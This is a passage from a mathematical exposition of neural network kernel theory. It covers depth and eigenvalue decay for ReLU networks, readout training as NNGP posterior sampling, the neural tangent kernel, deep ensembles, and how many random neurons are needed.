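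The coefficient has doubled, but the exponent is still 3/2. Each further layer adds another $a$ to the coefficient, so the constant $C$ grows in proportion to depth and the decay stays at $k^{-d-2}$. The deep and shallow function spaces are therefore the same, and their norms differ by at most a constant factor.

The one exception is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer and no biases. It can only produce even functions plus a linear one, because ReLU is the sum of $|z|/2$, which is even, and $z/2$, which is linear. Adding random biases or a second hidden layer removes the restriction.

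The theorem describes high degrees at a fixed depth, so the constants can still matter a lot. As the depth grows, a ReLU kernel approaches a constant, and every eigenvalue above degree 0 goes to zero. Regression with a thousand-layer ReLU kernel would be close to hopeless, even though the kernel has the same function space as a two-layer one. High degrees are also out of reach for images. The 784-dimensional space of MNIST digits has about 308,000 harmonics of degree 2, more than the number of training images, so most of what regression can learn there depends on the lowest degrees. Real images occupy far fewer than 784 directions, which makes the problem easier, but the theorem alone does not guarantee equal accuracy on them.

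Bietti and Bach therefore also measured it. They trained kernel ridge regression on 50,000 images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (%) | 98.60 | 98.67 | 98.66 | 98.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | 90.75 | 90.87 | 90.89 | 90.88 |

The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.16 points. A second layer helps very slightly, which Bietti and Bach attribute to the restriction on odd functions, and further layers make no difference. With a finite number of random neurons, depth can hurt. In a synthetic test with four-dimensional inputs and about $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer, one hidden layer predicted better than two.

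### Other activations

*Beyond ReLU* extends the result to activations that are smooth everywhere except at zero. The eigenvalue decay depends on $s$, the order of the lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero. It is 0 for the step function, which jumps itself, and 1 for ReLU, whose slope jumps. If $s$ is at least 1 and finite, the eigenvalues fall like $k^{-d-2s}$ at every depth. The activation's growth for large inputs does not affect this rate. The table assumes random biases and $h$ hidden layers.

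| Activation | $s$ | Eigenvalue decay | Does depth change the function space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | $k^{-(d-1+2^{1-h})}$ | Yes, it grows |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | 1 | $k^{-d-2}$ | No |
| CELU | 2 | $k^{-d-4}$ | No |
| tanh, GELU, SiLU | none | Faster than any power of $k$ | Not settled |
| Polynomial of degree $m$ | none | Zero above degree $m^h$ | Yes, it grows |

Leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, where ReLU has zero slope. SELU and CELU approach a constant exponentially as the input becomes more negative. GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU.

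The step function benefits from depth because its dual has a square-root term in its expansion ($\nu=1/2$), and composing the dual with itself gives $\nu=1/4$. Each layer halves the exponent, so the kernel gets rougher and its function space larger. However, gradient descent cannot train the hidden layers of a step network because the step function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. With a polynomial activation of degree $m$, each layer multiplies the highest degree the kernel can represent by $m$, so a deep quadratic network can represent polynomials that a shallow one cannot.

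For tanh and other infinitely smooth activations, the function spaces contain only very smooth functions at any depth, but *Beyond ReLU* leaves open whether the deep and shallow spaces are equal.

Random draws from the Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in the kernel's function space. On the ordinary sphere, functions in the ReLU kernel's space have 2.5 derivatives in a mean-square sense, counting fractional derivatives. *Beyond ReLU* proves that the random draws have only about 1.5. An infinitely wide ReLU network at initialisation therefore almost never computes a function in its kernel's space.

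So for ReLU and its close relatives, adding depth to a fully connected random network does not let its readout represent any new functions. Other work has constructed functions that deep networks represent with far fewer neurons than shallow ones. Bietti and Bach point out that many of these constructions need carefully chosen hidden weights, which no known algorithm can find efficiently. Random weights do not provide them either. Depth may still help a fixed kernel in convolutional networks, which their theorem does not cover. In fully connected ReLU networks, any large benefit of depth must come from something the fixed kernel leaves out, and the obvious candidate is feature learning, the change in the hidden layers during training.

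## Why training only the last layer gives the kernel's predictor

The kernel's predictions come from a formula, but a network's weights usually come from gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly takes a small step that reduces the training error. If the hidden layers stay frozen, the two procedures agree in the limit of infinite width. To prove this, we solve gradient descent exactly at finite width and then let the width grow. The random starting values of the readout add a random part to every prediction, and the spread of that part equals the uncertainty of a Gaussian process.

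### Gradient descent on the readout

To keep factors of $N$ out of the formulas, write the readout weights as $w_j=\sigma_w v_j/\sqrt N$ and the bias as $b=\sigma_b v_0$, where every $v_j$ starts as an independent standard Gaussian. The output is then $f(x)=g(x)^\top v$, with scaled features

$$g(x)=\Big(\sigma_b,\ \tfrac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt N}h_1(x),\ \dots,\ \tfrac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt N}h_N(x)\Big).$$

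The inner product of these features is

$$\hat K(x,x') = g(x)^\top g(x') = \sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\hat C(x,x').$$

This is the NNGP kernel with the empirical conjugate kernel in place of its limit, so we can call it the empirical NNGP kernel.

Hu and Huang, in *On the Random Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, work out the effect of one gradient step on one example. Suppose the output at $x$ is too high by $e$, and the loss is $e^2/2$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by $-\eta\,e\,g(x)$, so the output at any other input $x'$ changes by $-\eta\,e\,\hat K(x,x')$, where $\hat K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of the two inputs.

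For $n$ training examples, let $\mathbf f_t$ be the list of outputs on the training inputs at time $t$, and let $\hat K$ without arguments be the $n\times n$ table of similarities between them. When the steps are small, we can treat gradient descent as a continuous process, and adding up the effects of all the examples gives

$$\frac{d\mathbf f_t}{dt} = -\eta\,\hat K\,(\mathbf f_t-y).$$

The table $\hat K$ depends only on the frozen layers, so it stays constant during training. This makes the equation linear, with the solution

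$$\mathbf f_t = y+e^{-\eta\hat Kt}(\mathbf f_0-y).$$

At a new input, the output changes at the rate $-\eta\,\hat k(x)^\top(\mathbf f_t-y)$, where $\hat k(x)$ lists the similarities of $x$ to the training inputs. Integrating this over time gives

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x)+\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\hat Kt}\big)(y-\mathbf f_0).$$

The exponential vanishes as $t\to\infty$, which leaves

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x)+\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}(y-\mathbf f_0).$$

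If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, this is kernel regression without a ridge, the same predictor as the minimum-norm readout. Otherwise, training adds to the starting function a kernel regression fit to the starting errors. The formula holds at any width for which $\hat K$ is invertible, which requires at least about as many neurons as training examples.

In discrete time, $(I-\eta\hat K)^s$ replaces the exponential after $s$ steps, and training converges if $\eta$ is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $\hat K$. Each step moves $v$ by a linear combination of the training examples' features, and only one vector that differs from $v_0$ by such a combination fits all the targets. Gradient descent therefore ends at the same predictor with or without momentum or random batches, if it reaches zero training error. The optimiser Adam rescales each weight's step separately,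 so it can end at a different predictor.

Stopping training early has an effect similar to adding a ridge. If the starting errors form an eigenvector of $\hat K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, training has corrected a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of them at time $t$, while a ridge $\sigma^2$ would correct a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. Both leave errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues mostly uncorrected.

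### Letting the width grow

For a fixed training set, the predictor depends on the hidden layers through a finite number of similarities, $n(n+1)/2$ between training examples and $n$ for each test input. As the layers widen, each similarity converges to its value under the NNGP kernel $K$. Matrix inversion is continuous near an invertible matrix, so if $K$ is invertible on the training inputs, the correction $\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}(y-\mathbf f_0)$ approaches the one computed with $K$. The smallest eigenvalue of $\hat K$ also stays bounded away from zero, so the approximation holds for all training times at once.

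The argument fixes the number of examples $n$ and lets the width go to infinity. As $n$ grows, the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ usually shrinks and small errors in the similarities affect the predictor more, so the width needed for a given accuracy depends on $n$.

### Random starting readouts give the posterior

A real readout starts at random, so $f_0$ is not zero. Rearranging the converged prediction separates the data from the randomness:

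$$f_\infty(x) = \underbrace{\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}y}_{\text{depends on the targets}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}\mathbf f_0}_{r(x)}.$$

Consider many networks that share the same hidden layers but start from different random readouts. Their starting functions $f_0$ are draws from a Gaussian process with covariance $\hat K$. The residual $r(x)$ is what remains of $f_0(x)$ after subtracting its best linear prediction from the starting outputs on the training inputs. Its covariance with these outputs is

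$$\hat k(x)^\top-\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}\hat K=0,$$

and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. So $r(x)$ is independent of $\mathbf f_0$.

Conditioning the random function on the values $y$ at the training inputs replaces $\mathbf f_0$ by $y$ in the best linear prediction and leaves $r(x)$ unchanged, because $r(x)$ is independent of $\mathbf f_0$. Gradient descent on the readout does the same, so the trained function has exactly the distribution of the noise-free posterior. Its mean is the term that depends on $y$, and its variance is that of $r(x)$, which is $\hat K(x,x)-\hat k(x)^\top\hat K^{-1}\hat k(x)$.

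This is exact at finite width when the hidden layers are fixed. As the width grows, $\hat K$ converges to the NNGP kernel, so networks with different hidden layers also follow the same distribution. In the limit, each trained network is one sample from the NNGP posterior.

This lets you sample from a posterior without inverting a matrix, by drawing a random function and training it on the data. Matthews, Hron and colleagues named the method "sample-then-optimize" in a paper for the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. It works for any model that is linear in its trained weights. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022) uses it for gradient boosting, which adds up many simple models one at a time.

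Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, applied the argument to deep networks and followed the distribution during training as well. At time $t$, the variance at a new input is

$$K(x,x)-k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-2\eta Kt}\big)k(x),$$

which starts at the prior variance and falls to the posterior variance.

### A worked prediction

In this example, the network has one hidden layer of scaled ReLU neurons, $\phi(z)=\sqrt2\max(0,z)$, with hidden weights of variance 1, no biases and $\sigma_w^2=1$, so the NNGP kernel equals the conjugate kernel. The training inputs are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(0,1)$ with label $-1$. The test input is $(0.866,\,0.5)$, which is at 30° to $(1,0)$ and 60° to $(0,1)$.

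The arc-cosine formula gives the similarities. Each training input has similarity 1 to itself and 0.318 to the other one, and the test input has similarity 0.881 to $(1,0)$ and 0.609 to $(0,1)$. So

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.318\\0.318&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0.764\\0.366\end{pmatrix}.$$

Weighting the two labels by these numbers gives a prediction of $0.764-0.366\approx0.40$. The variance is $1-(0.764\times0.881+0.366\times0.609)\approx0.104$, so the standard deviation is 0.32. If we trained the readouts of many very wide networks on these two examples, about two thirds of them would predict a value between 0.08 and 0.72 at the test input, and about 11 percent would predict a negative value.

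The vector of the two labels is an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $1-0.318=0.682$, so the average prediction at time $t$ is $0.40\,(1-e^{-0.682\,\eta t})$. With $\eta=1$, training goes as follows.

| Training time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The variance settles before the mean does because most of the reduction in variance comes from learning that both training outputs are near their targets on average, which is the pattern with the larger eigenvalue, 1.318.

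A linear model on the raw inputs, with no hidden layer, has minimum-norm weights $(1,-1)$ and predicts $0.866-0.5\approx0.37$, close to the kernel's prediction. The two differ more at $(0,-1)$, directly opposite the second training input. The linear model predicts $+1$ there because negating its input negates its output. The kernel predicts only 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.94, because this input has similarity 0 to $(0,1)$ and only 0.318 to $(1,0)$.

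### Other starting points, penalties and losses

If the readout starts at zero, both $f_0$ and the random term $r(x)$ are zero. The network then converges to the posterior mean, and its predictions vary between draws only because the hidden layers do. This variation disappears as the hidden layers widen. Subtracting the starting function from the output throughout training also removes the random term. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025) use such a shifted network in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, and they can add any function in place of the one subtracted, which then acts as the prior mean.

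With a ridge penalty, it matters where the penalty pulls the weights. Adding $\frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2$ to the loss gives it a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. The result is kernel ridge regression with ridge $\beta$, and the random term disappears. A penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|v-v_0\|^2$ on the distance from the starting weights preserves some of the randomness:

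$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^\top(K+\beta I)^{-1}(y-\mathbf f_0).$$

The average over random starts is the posterior mean for targets with noise of variance $\beta$, but the variance over random starts is smaller than the posterior variance by $\beta\|a\|^2$, where $a=(K+\beta I)^{-1}k(x)$. This happens because every network is trained on the same targets, even though the model includes noise in them. Adding independent noise of variance $\beta$ to each network's targets makes up the difference exactly. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) takes this method from work by Osband and colleagues on reinforcement learning, and traces related ideas back to astrophysics.

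In the worked example with $\beta=0.1$, the average prediction falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The standard deviation is 0.33 if all networks are trained on the same labels. If each network is trained on its own noisy labels, it is 0.41, which is the correct value for the posterior.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, turns the outputs into class probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. The outputs for each class then follow

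$$\frac{d\mathbf f_t}{dt}=-\eta\,\hat K\,(p_t-y),$$

where $p_t$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for examples of that class and 0 for the others. Training still depends on the inputs only through $\hat K$. But the probabilities are a nonlinear function of the outputs, so there is no closed-form solution, and Lee and colleagues solve the equation numerically.

The outputs may also never converge, because if the features separate the classes, making all the outputs larger always reduces the loss. Lee and colleagues observed outputs still growing late in training. The starting function stays the same size, so it has less and less influence on the predicted class, and the trained networks stop being samples from a posterior. The posterior for class labels is also not Gaussian, and computing it requires approximation or sampling. For these reasons, much of the work on NNGP kernels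 treats class labels as numbers and uses squared error.

### Daniely's guarantee for training every layer

Freezing the hidden layers makes the problem solvable, but practitioners usually train all the layers. In 2017 Daniely proved that training the whole network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples for each step, does at least nearly as well as the best function of limited norm in the conjugate kernel's function space.

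The theorem concerns SGD on a network whose hidden weights start at random and whose readout starts at zero. For any norm bound $M$ and accuracy $\varepsilon$, if the learning rate is small enough and the width and number of steps are large enough, then with high probability over the starting weights, the expected loss at some step is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss of the best function with norm at most $M$. The width and number of steps needed grow only polynomially with $M$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The loss must be convex with bounded slope, and the activation must be either ReLU or smooth and bounded. The inputs can have any distribution, and the depth can be as large as the logarithm of the number of input variables. Earlier polynomial-time guarantees for SGD on standard networks covered only one hidden layer.

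The proof starts from training the last layer alone:

1. At the start, some readout $W^*$ on the random features already performs nearly as well as the best function of norm $M$. It is also small, with a norm of at most about $M/\sqrt N$.
2. If SGD trained only the readout, standard results on convex problems would guarantee that it does nearly as well as $W^*$ at some step.
3. With a small learning rate, the hidden weights change so slowly that $W^*$ remains a good readout throughout training. The convex argument therefore still applies when all the weights move.

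A zero readout starts close to $W^*$, but a random readout has a norm of about 1, which puts it too far from $W^*$ for the second step. Daniely proved a weaker result for random readouts. It covers classification with logistic loss when a function in the kernel's space separates the data with a margin, and it guarantees success with a probability of only one quarter.

SGD on a large enough network therefore learns polynomials of fixed degree with moderate coefficients in polynomial time. It can also learn any continuous function on the sphere, but this may require an enormous network and very long training.

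With the depth fixed and logarithms left out, the ReLU theorem requires a width that grows like $M^6/\varepsilon^4$. Learning functions of norm $M$ takes about $M^2$ examples, so for a network of width $N$ the theorem guarantees learning only for classes that need about $N^{1/3}$ examples. Daniely calls the number of examples needed to learn a class its capacity. The class of all functions that a network with $N$ inputs and one hidden layer of $N$ neurons can compute has a capacity of order $N^2$. For $N=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, the guarantee covers a class of capacity 10, while the network can represent a class of capacity one million. Daniely challenged readers to prove that SGD learns any class whose capacity grows faster than $N$.

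The theorem gives a lower bound on how well SGD does. It doesn't determine which function the fully trained network computes, or whether a very wide network trained from a random start makes the same predictions as the conjugate kernel.

### The neural tangent kernel

In general it does not. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that a different kernel governs the training of all the layers. To derive it, repeat the single gradient step, now with every weight in the network. Correcting an error $e$ at $x$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,e\,\nabla f(x)$, where $\nabla f(x)$ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. To first order, the output at $x'$ changes by $-\eta\,e\,\hat\Theta(x,x')$, where

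$$\hat\Theta(x,x')=\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x')$$

is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, work it out for one hidden layer. For a network $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_j v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)$ without biases,

$$\hat\Theta(x,x')=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\phi(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi(u_j\cdot x')\;+\;\frac{x\cdot x'}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N v_j^2\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(u_j\cdot x').$$

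The derivatives with respect to the readout weights give the left-hand sum, which is the empirical conjugate kernel. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights give the rest. As the width grows, both sums converge to their expected values, and since $v_j^2$ has mean 1,

$$\Theta(x,x')=C(x,x')+(x\cdot x')\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(u\cdot x)\,\phi'(u\cdot x')\big].$$

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For scaled ReLU neurons and unit-length inputs at an angle $\theta$, the added term is $\cos\theta\,(1-\theta/\pi)$, which is the inner product of the inputs times Cho and Saul's step kernel.

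The worked example needs only new similarities. Each input now has similarity 2 to itself, and the training inputs still have similarity 0.318 to each other, because the added term is zero for orthogonal inputs. The test input has similarity $0.881+0.722=1.603$ to $(1,0)$ and $0.609+0.333=0.942$ to $(0,1)$. The prediction is

$$\frac{1.603-0.942}{2-0.318}\approx0.39,$$

almost the same as the conjugate kernel's 0.40. At $(0,-1)$, however, the NTK predicts 0.19 and the conjugate kernel 0.47. The two kernels agree between the training inputs and separate away from them.

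For deeper networks, the same calculation gives a recursion that runs alongside that of the NNGP kernel. Let $\dot F$ be the expectation $F$ with $\phi'$ in place of $\phi$. Then $\Theta^1=K^1$, and

$$\Theta^{l}(x,x')=K^{l}(x,x')+\sigma_w^2\,\dot F(c,q,q')\,\Theta^{l-1}(x,x'),$$

where $c$, $q$ and $q'$ are again the covariance and variances from $K^{l-1}$. The term $K^l$ comes from the weights and biases of layer $l$ itself. The other term comes from all the earlier layers, whose effect on the output passes through the slopes $\phi'$ of the neurons. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, the NTK is $\Theta^{L+1}$, so it equals the NNGP kernel plus one further term for each hidden layer.

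For two identical inputs, $\sigma_w^2\dot F$ is the slope $\chi_1$ that separates the ordered and chaotic phases. At ReLU's critical point, this slope is 1. In a network like the one in the example, each layer therefore adds 1 for an input of length 1, so $\Theta(x,x)=L+1$. The readout contributes $1/(L+1)$ of this total, which is half with one hidden layer and a tenth with nine.

### When full training still gives the conjugate kernel

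In two cases, training every layer of a very wide network also gives the conjugate kernel's predictions. One is when the readout starts at zero, as in Daniely's main theorems. With one hidden layer, the kernel's hidden-layer term contains the factors $v_j^2$, which start at zero. They stay close to zero in a very wide layer because each readout weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt N$, so the term disappears in the limit. The same happens in deeper networks because every hidden gradient passes through the readout.

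The other case depends on how the weights are scaled. The derivation above applies gradient descent to $v_j$, a weight with variance 1 that the network multiplies by $1/\sqrt N$. Most software instead trains the raw weight $w_j=v_j/\sqrt N$. The network starts as the same function, but Golikov and colleagues show that for one hidden layer, the readout's part of the kernel now grows in proportion to $N$ while the hidden weights' part stays the same size. A stable learning rate must shrink like $1/N$, so only the readout learns in the limit. With several hidden layers, the weights between them still contribute, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that the first layer and the biases stop learning if all the weights share one learning rate.

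### How little the hidden layers move

The NTK gives a usable formula for full training only if it stays constant while the weights change. The reason it does is that very wide networks need only tiny changes to fit a fixed training set. If we train the readout alone, the total squared change in its weights is

$$\|v_\infty-v_0\|^2=(y-\mathbf f_0)^\top\hat K^{-1}(y-\mathbf f_0),$$

which does not grow with the width. In the worked example with a zero starting function, it is about 2.9. Divided among 10,000 neurons, this means a typical change of 0.017 in weights that start with a standard deviation of 1.

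When all the layers train, hidden and readout weights each move by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. The output is a sum of $N$ terms with a factor $1/\sqrt N$ in front. A change in one weight of each term contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\times N\times\frac{1}{\sqrt N}=1$$

in order of magnitude, so the network can fit the data. The effect of changing a neuron's hidden weight and its readout weight together is smaller by another factor $1/\sqrt N$ and vanishes in the limit. The network therefore behaves as a linear function of all its weights, with the gradients at the start as its features.

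Training the hidden layers changes the predictions even though each hidden activation barely moves. Each neuron shifts in the direction that reduces the loss given its readout weight, and $N$ such shifts add up to a finite change in the output. The predictions therefore differ from those of the conjugate kernel, which correspond to frozen random features.

Lee and colleagues proved that, as the width $N$ grows, the largest difference between a network's output and that of its linear approximation at any time during training shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. The theorem assumes squared error, a fixed training set, an invertible NTK and an activation whose slope changes continuously, which excludes ReLU. The learning rate must also be below 2 divided by the sum of the NTK's smallest and largest eigenvalues, which is 0.5 in the worked example.

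They measured the movement in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. Relative to their starting size, the weights of the first and last layers changed in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, and those between hidden layers in proportion to $1/N$. This is because the total change in each layer stays about the same size as the network widens, but a matrix between two hidden layers has $N^2$ weights and so starts out much larger than the first or last layer, whose number of weights is proportional to $N$. The empirical NNGP kernel and the empirical NTK both changed by roughly $1/N$. The empirical NNGP kernel is computed directly from the hidden activations, so its small change shows that they hardly moved.

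In the lazy regime, a fixed kernel describes the network throughout training. Lee and colleagues found that the fixed kernel's predictions also held for a convolutional network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The error of the linear approximation shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples, so whether a network counts as "very wide" depends on the amount of training data. Many practical networks leave the lazy regime.

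### A test with a hundred wide networks

If all the layers train, the converged prediction has the same form as before, with the NTK in place of the NNGP kernel:

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta_x^\top\Theta^{-1}y+\big(f_0(x)-\Theta_x^\top\Theta^{-1}\mathbf f_0\big),$$

where $\Theta_x$ lists the similarities of $x$ to the training inputs under the NTK. The starting function, however, is still a draw from the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel. The bracket subtracts a linear prediction of $f_0(x)$ that uses the wrong kernel, so what remains is generally correlated with $\mathbf f_0$ and training no longer amounts to conditioning. The fully trained networks follow a Gaussian process, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. An exception is a network with the identity as its activation and no biases, whose NTK is a multiple of its NNGP kernel.

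This also means that the NNGP posterior variance is never larger than the variance of fully trained networks. The NNGP posterior variance is the smallest expected squared error that any linear prediction of $f_0(x)$ from $\mathbf f_0$ can have, and full training corresponds to a linear prediction with other coefficients. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.322 for the NNGP posterior and 0.323 for fully trained networks.

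To test the formulas, Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks from different random starts on 128 examples. Each network had three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, a weight variance of 1.5 and no biases. They evaluated the networks at inputs on the line between two training examples from different classes. At every stage of training, the average and spread of the 100 outputs closely followed the NTK formula. The NNGP posterior, which describes the same networks with only the readout trained, was similar but visibly different.

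A hundred networks of this size test the mean and variance well, but not rare outcomes. Together, the theorem and the experiment show that the NNGP kernel describes a wide network at random initialization and after training only its last layer, while the NTK describes how the network changes when all its layers train.

### Ensembles and posteriors

Practitioners often train a deep ensemble, a group of networks with different random starts, and use the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If only the readouts are trained, this disagreement equals the uncertainty of the NNGP posterior. If the networks are fully trained, it doesn't correspond to a posterior's uncertainty. He and colleagues attribute this to missing variance, since the starting function has covariance $K$ while the NTK $\Theta$ governs training. They therefore add a fixed random function with covariance $\Theta-K$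 to each network before training. The sum starts with covariance $\Theta$, so the argument for the readout applies again, with the NTK as the prior's kernel.

He and colleagues also prove that the corrected ensembles make more conservative predictions. In the worked example, the standard deviation at the test input rises from 0.32 to 0.69, while the average prediction stays at 0.39. The larger value is correct only if you accept a prior whose covariance is the NTK, and the data don't require that prior.

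Random network distillation needs no labels. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training inputs, and uses the squared error at a new input as a sign of how unfamiliar that input is. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that for infinitely wide networks of the same architecture, half the expected squared error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. This is because the difference between the two randomly initialized networks behaves like an ordinary network trained on targets of zero, but with twice the starting variance.

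By the same reasoning, if we freeze the copying network's hidden layers and train only its readout, half its expected squared error is the NNGP posterior variance, which is 0.104 in the worked example. For fully trained networks, Zanger and colleagues use the construction of He and colleagues to change the fixed random target so that the copying errors become samples from the NTK posterior centred at zero. In a test with ten training points in three dimensions, the gap between the copying errors and the ensemble variances shrank as they widened the networks, for both the standard and the modified version.

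## How many random neurons are enough

Training the readout of a frozen network matches kernel regression with the conjugate kernel only in the limit of infinite width. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and how many they need depends on what must be accurate. A few hundred neurons give a rough estimate of the kernel for one pair of inputs. Estimating the whole kernel matrix accurately can take far more neurons than there are training examples, but good predictions often need far fewer.

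### One similarity

For two orthogonal inputs of length 1 and one hidden layer of scaled ReLU neurons, the conjugate kernel is $1/\pi\approx0.318$. Each neuron contributes $2\max(0,u)\max(0,v)$ to the empirical kernel, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians. Three neurons in four contribute nothing, because $u$ or $v$ is negative. The contribution has mean $1/\pi$ and mean square $4\times\frac12\times\frac12=1$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-1/\pi^2}\approx0.95$.

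The empirical kernel averages $N$ of these, so its standard deviation is $0.95/\sqrt N$. With 100 neurons this is 0.095, almost a third of the kernel's value. With 10,000 neurons it is 0.0095.

The similarity of an input to itself is noisier. Its variance is about $5L/N$ for $L$ hidden ReLU layers of $N$ neurons each, when $5L/N$ is small. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 therefore takes about 500 neurons with one hidden layer and about 5,000 per layer with ten.

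Daniely and colleagues proved upper bounds on the width required. For a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh, the error for a given pair of inputs is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{(4B^4)^{L+1}\,\log(8L/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the activation and its slope, in units of the activation's root mean square. For ReLU, a width of order

$$\frac{L^2\log(L/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

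is enough, provided that $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/L$.

The required width grows differently with depth for ReLU and bounded activations because errors accumulate differently. Each layer multiplies any error in the similarities from the layer below by the slope of the dual activation. The ReLU's dual has a slope of at most 1, so the layers' errors at worst add up. To keep the total error within $\varepsilon$, each of the $L$ layers can contribute $\varepsilon/L$, which requires a width proportional to $L^2/\varepsilon^2$. For bounded activations, the proof allows the error to grow by a constant factor at every layer, so the width it requires is exponential in depth.

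For tanh, $B$ is about 1.6, so each extra layer multiplies the required width by about 26. For three hidden layers, an error of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, the bound gives a width of about 340 million neurons per layer. This is very pessimistic. The correlation map has a slope of at most 1 on the critical line, so a tanh network initialised there should need far fewer neurons.

The same paper bounds the width at which the readout can imitate every function in the kernel's function space up to norm $M$. For each such function, some readout of norm at most $\sqrt2M$ has an expected loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher, and the reverse holds too. The required width depends on depth as before, but now grows like $M^4/\varepsilon^4$. The fourth powers appear because an error of $\eta$ in the similarities can shift a function of norm $M$ by about $M\sqrt\eta$, so $\eta$ must be as small as $\varepsilon^2/M^2$.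 For $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives a hundred million neurons before constants. Daniely and colleagues acknowledged that this growth is rather large and left open whether it could be improved.

### A table of similarities

Kernel regression inverts the $n\times n$ table of similarities between training examples, and a table can be badly wrong even if each entry is nearly right. Suppose the true table is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues equal 1, and the features are Gaussian. The eigenvalues of the empirical table then spread over the interval

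$$\Big(1-\sqrt{n/N}\Big)^2\quad\text{to}\quad\Big(1+\sqrt{n/N}\Big)^2$$

when $n$ and $N$ are large. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 neurons, a typical entry is off by only 0.01, but the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4. The small errors in 10,000 columns combine. With four times as many neurons as examples the range is 0.25 to 2.25, and even with a hundred times as many it is 0.81 to 1.21.

If regression needed the whole table, frozen networks would therefore need many more neurons than examples. Under Rahimi and Recht's early bound on the extra test error, of order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt N$, they still need about as many neurons as examples before the second term stops mattering. At that width, training the readout takes as much computation as kernel regression.

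In *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, Rudi and Rosasco (2016) proved that, for squared error, about $\sqrt n\log n$ random features are enough to match the $1/\sqrt n$ error bound of full kernel ridge regression. For a million examples, that is about 14,000 features, ignoring constants. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training time falls from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$, and memory from $n^2$ to $n\sqrt n$.

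A rough count explains the square root. In the notation used here, their ridge is $\sqrt n$. If each input's similarity to itself is at most 1, the eigenvalues of the kernel table add up to at most $n$, so at most $\sqrt n$ of them can exceed the ridge. Regression largely suppresses the patterns with smaller eigenvalues, so the network has to reproduce only about $\sqrt n$ patterns. The logarithm allows for an unlucky draw of random neurons.

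The theorem assumes that the targets and features are bounded and that the kernel's function space contains a best predictor. Gaussian weights make ReLU features unbounded, but drawing each weight vector from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ bounds them and leaves the ReLU kernel unchanged. Depth is a more serious limitation, because the theorem requires independent features. Neurons in the last layer of a deep network are independent only once the layers below are fixed, so the theorem compares the network with the kernel defined by those fixed layers. That kernel differs from the conjugate kernel by the errors that the lower layers introduce.

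### Finite width as extra ridge

With one hidden layer, the empirical kernel equals the conjugate kernel on average at every width. But averaging the predictions of many narrow frozen networks does not give the conjugate kernel's prediction, because the prediction is a nonlinear function of the kernel.

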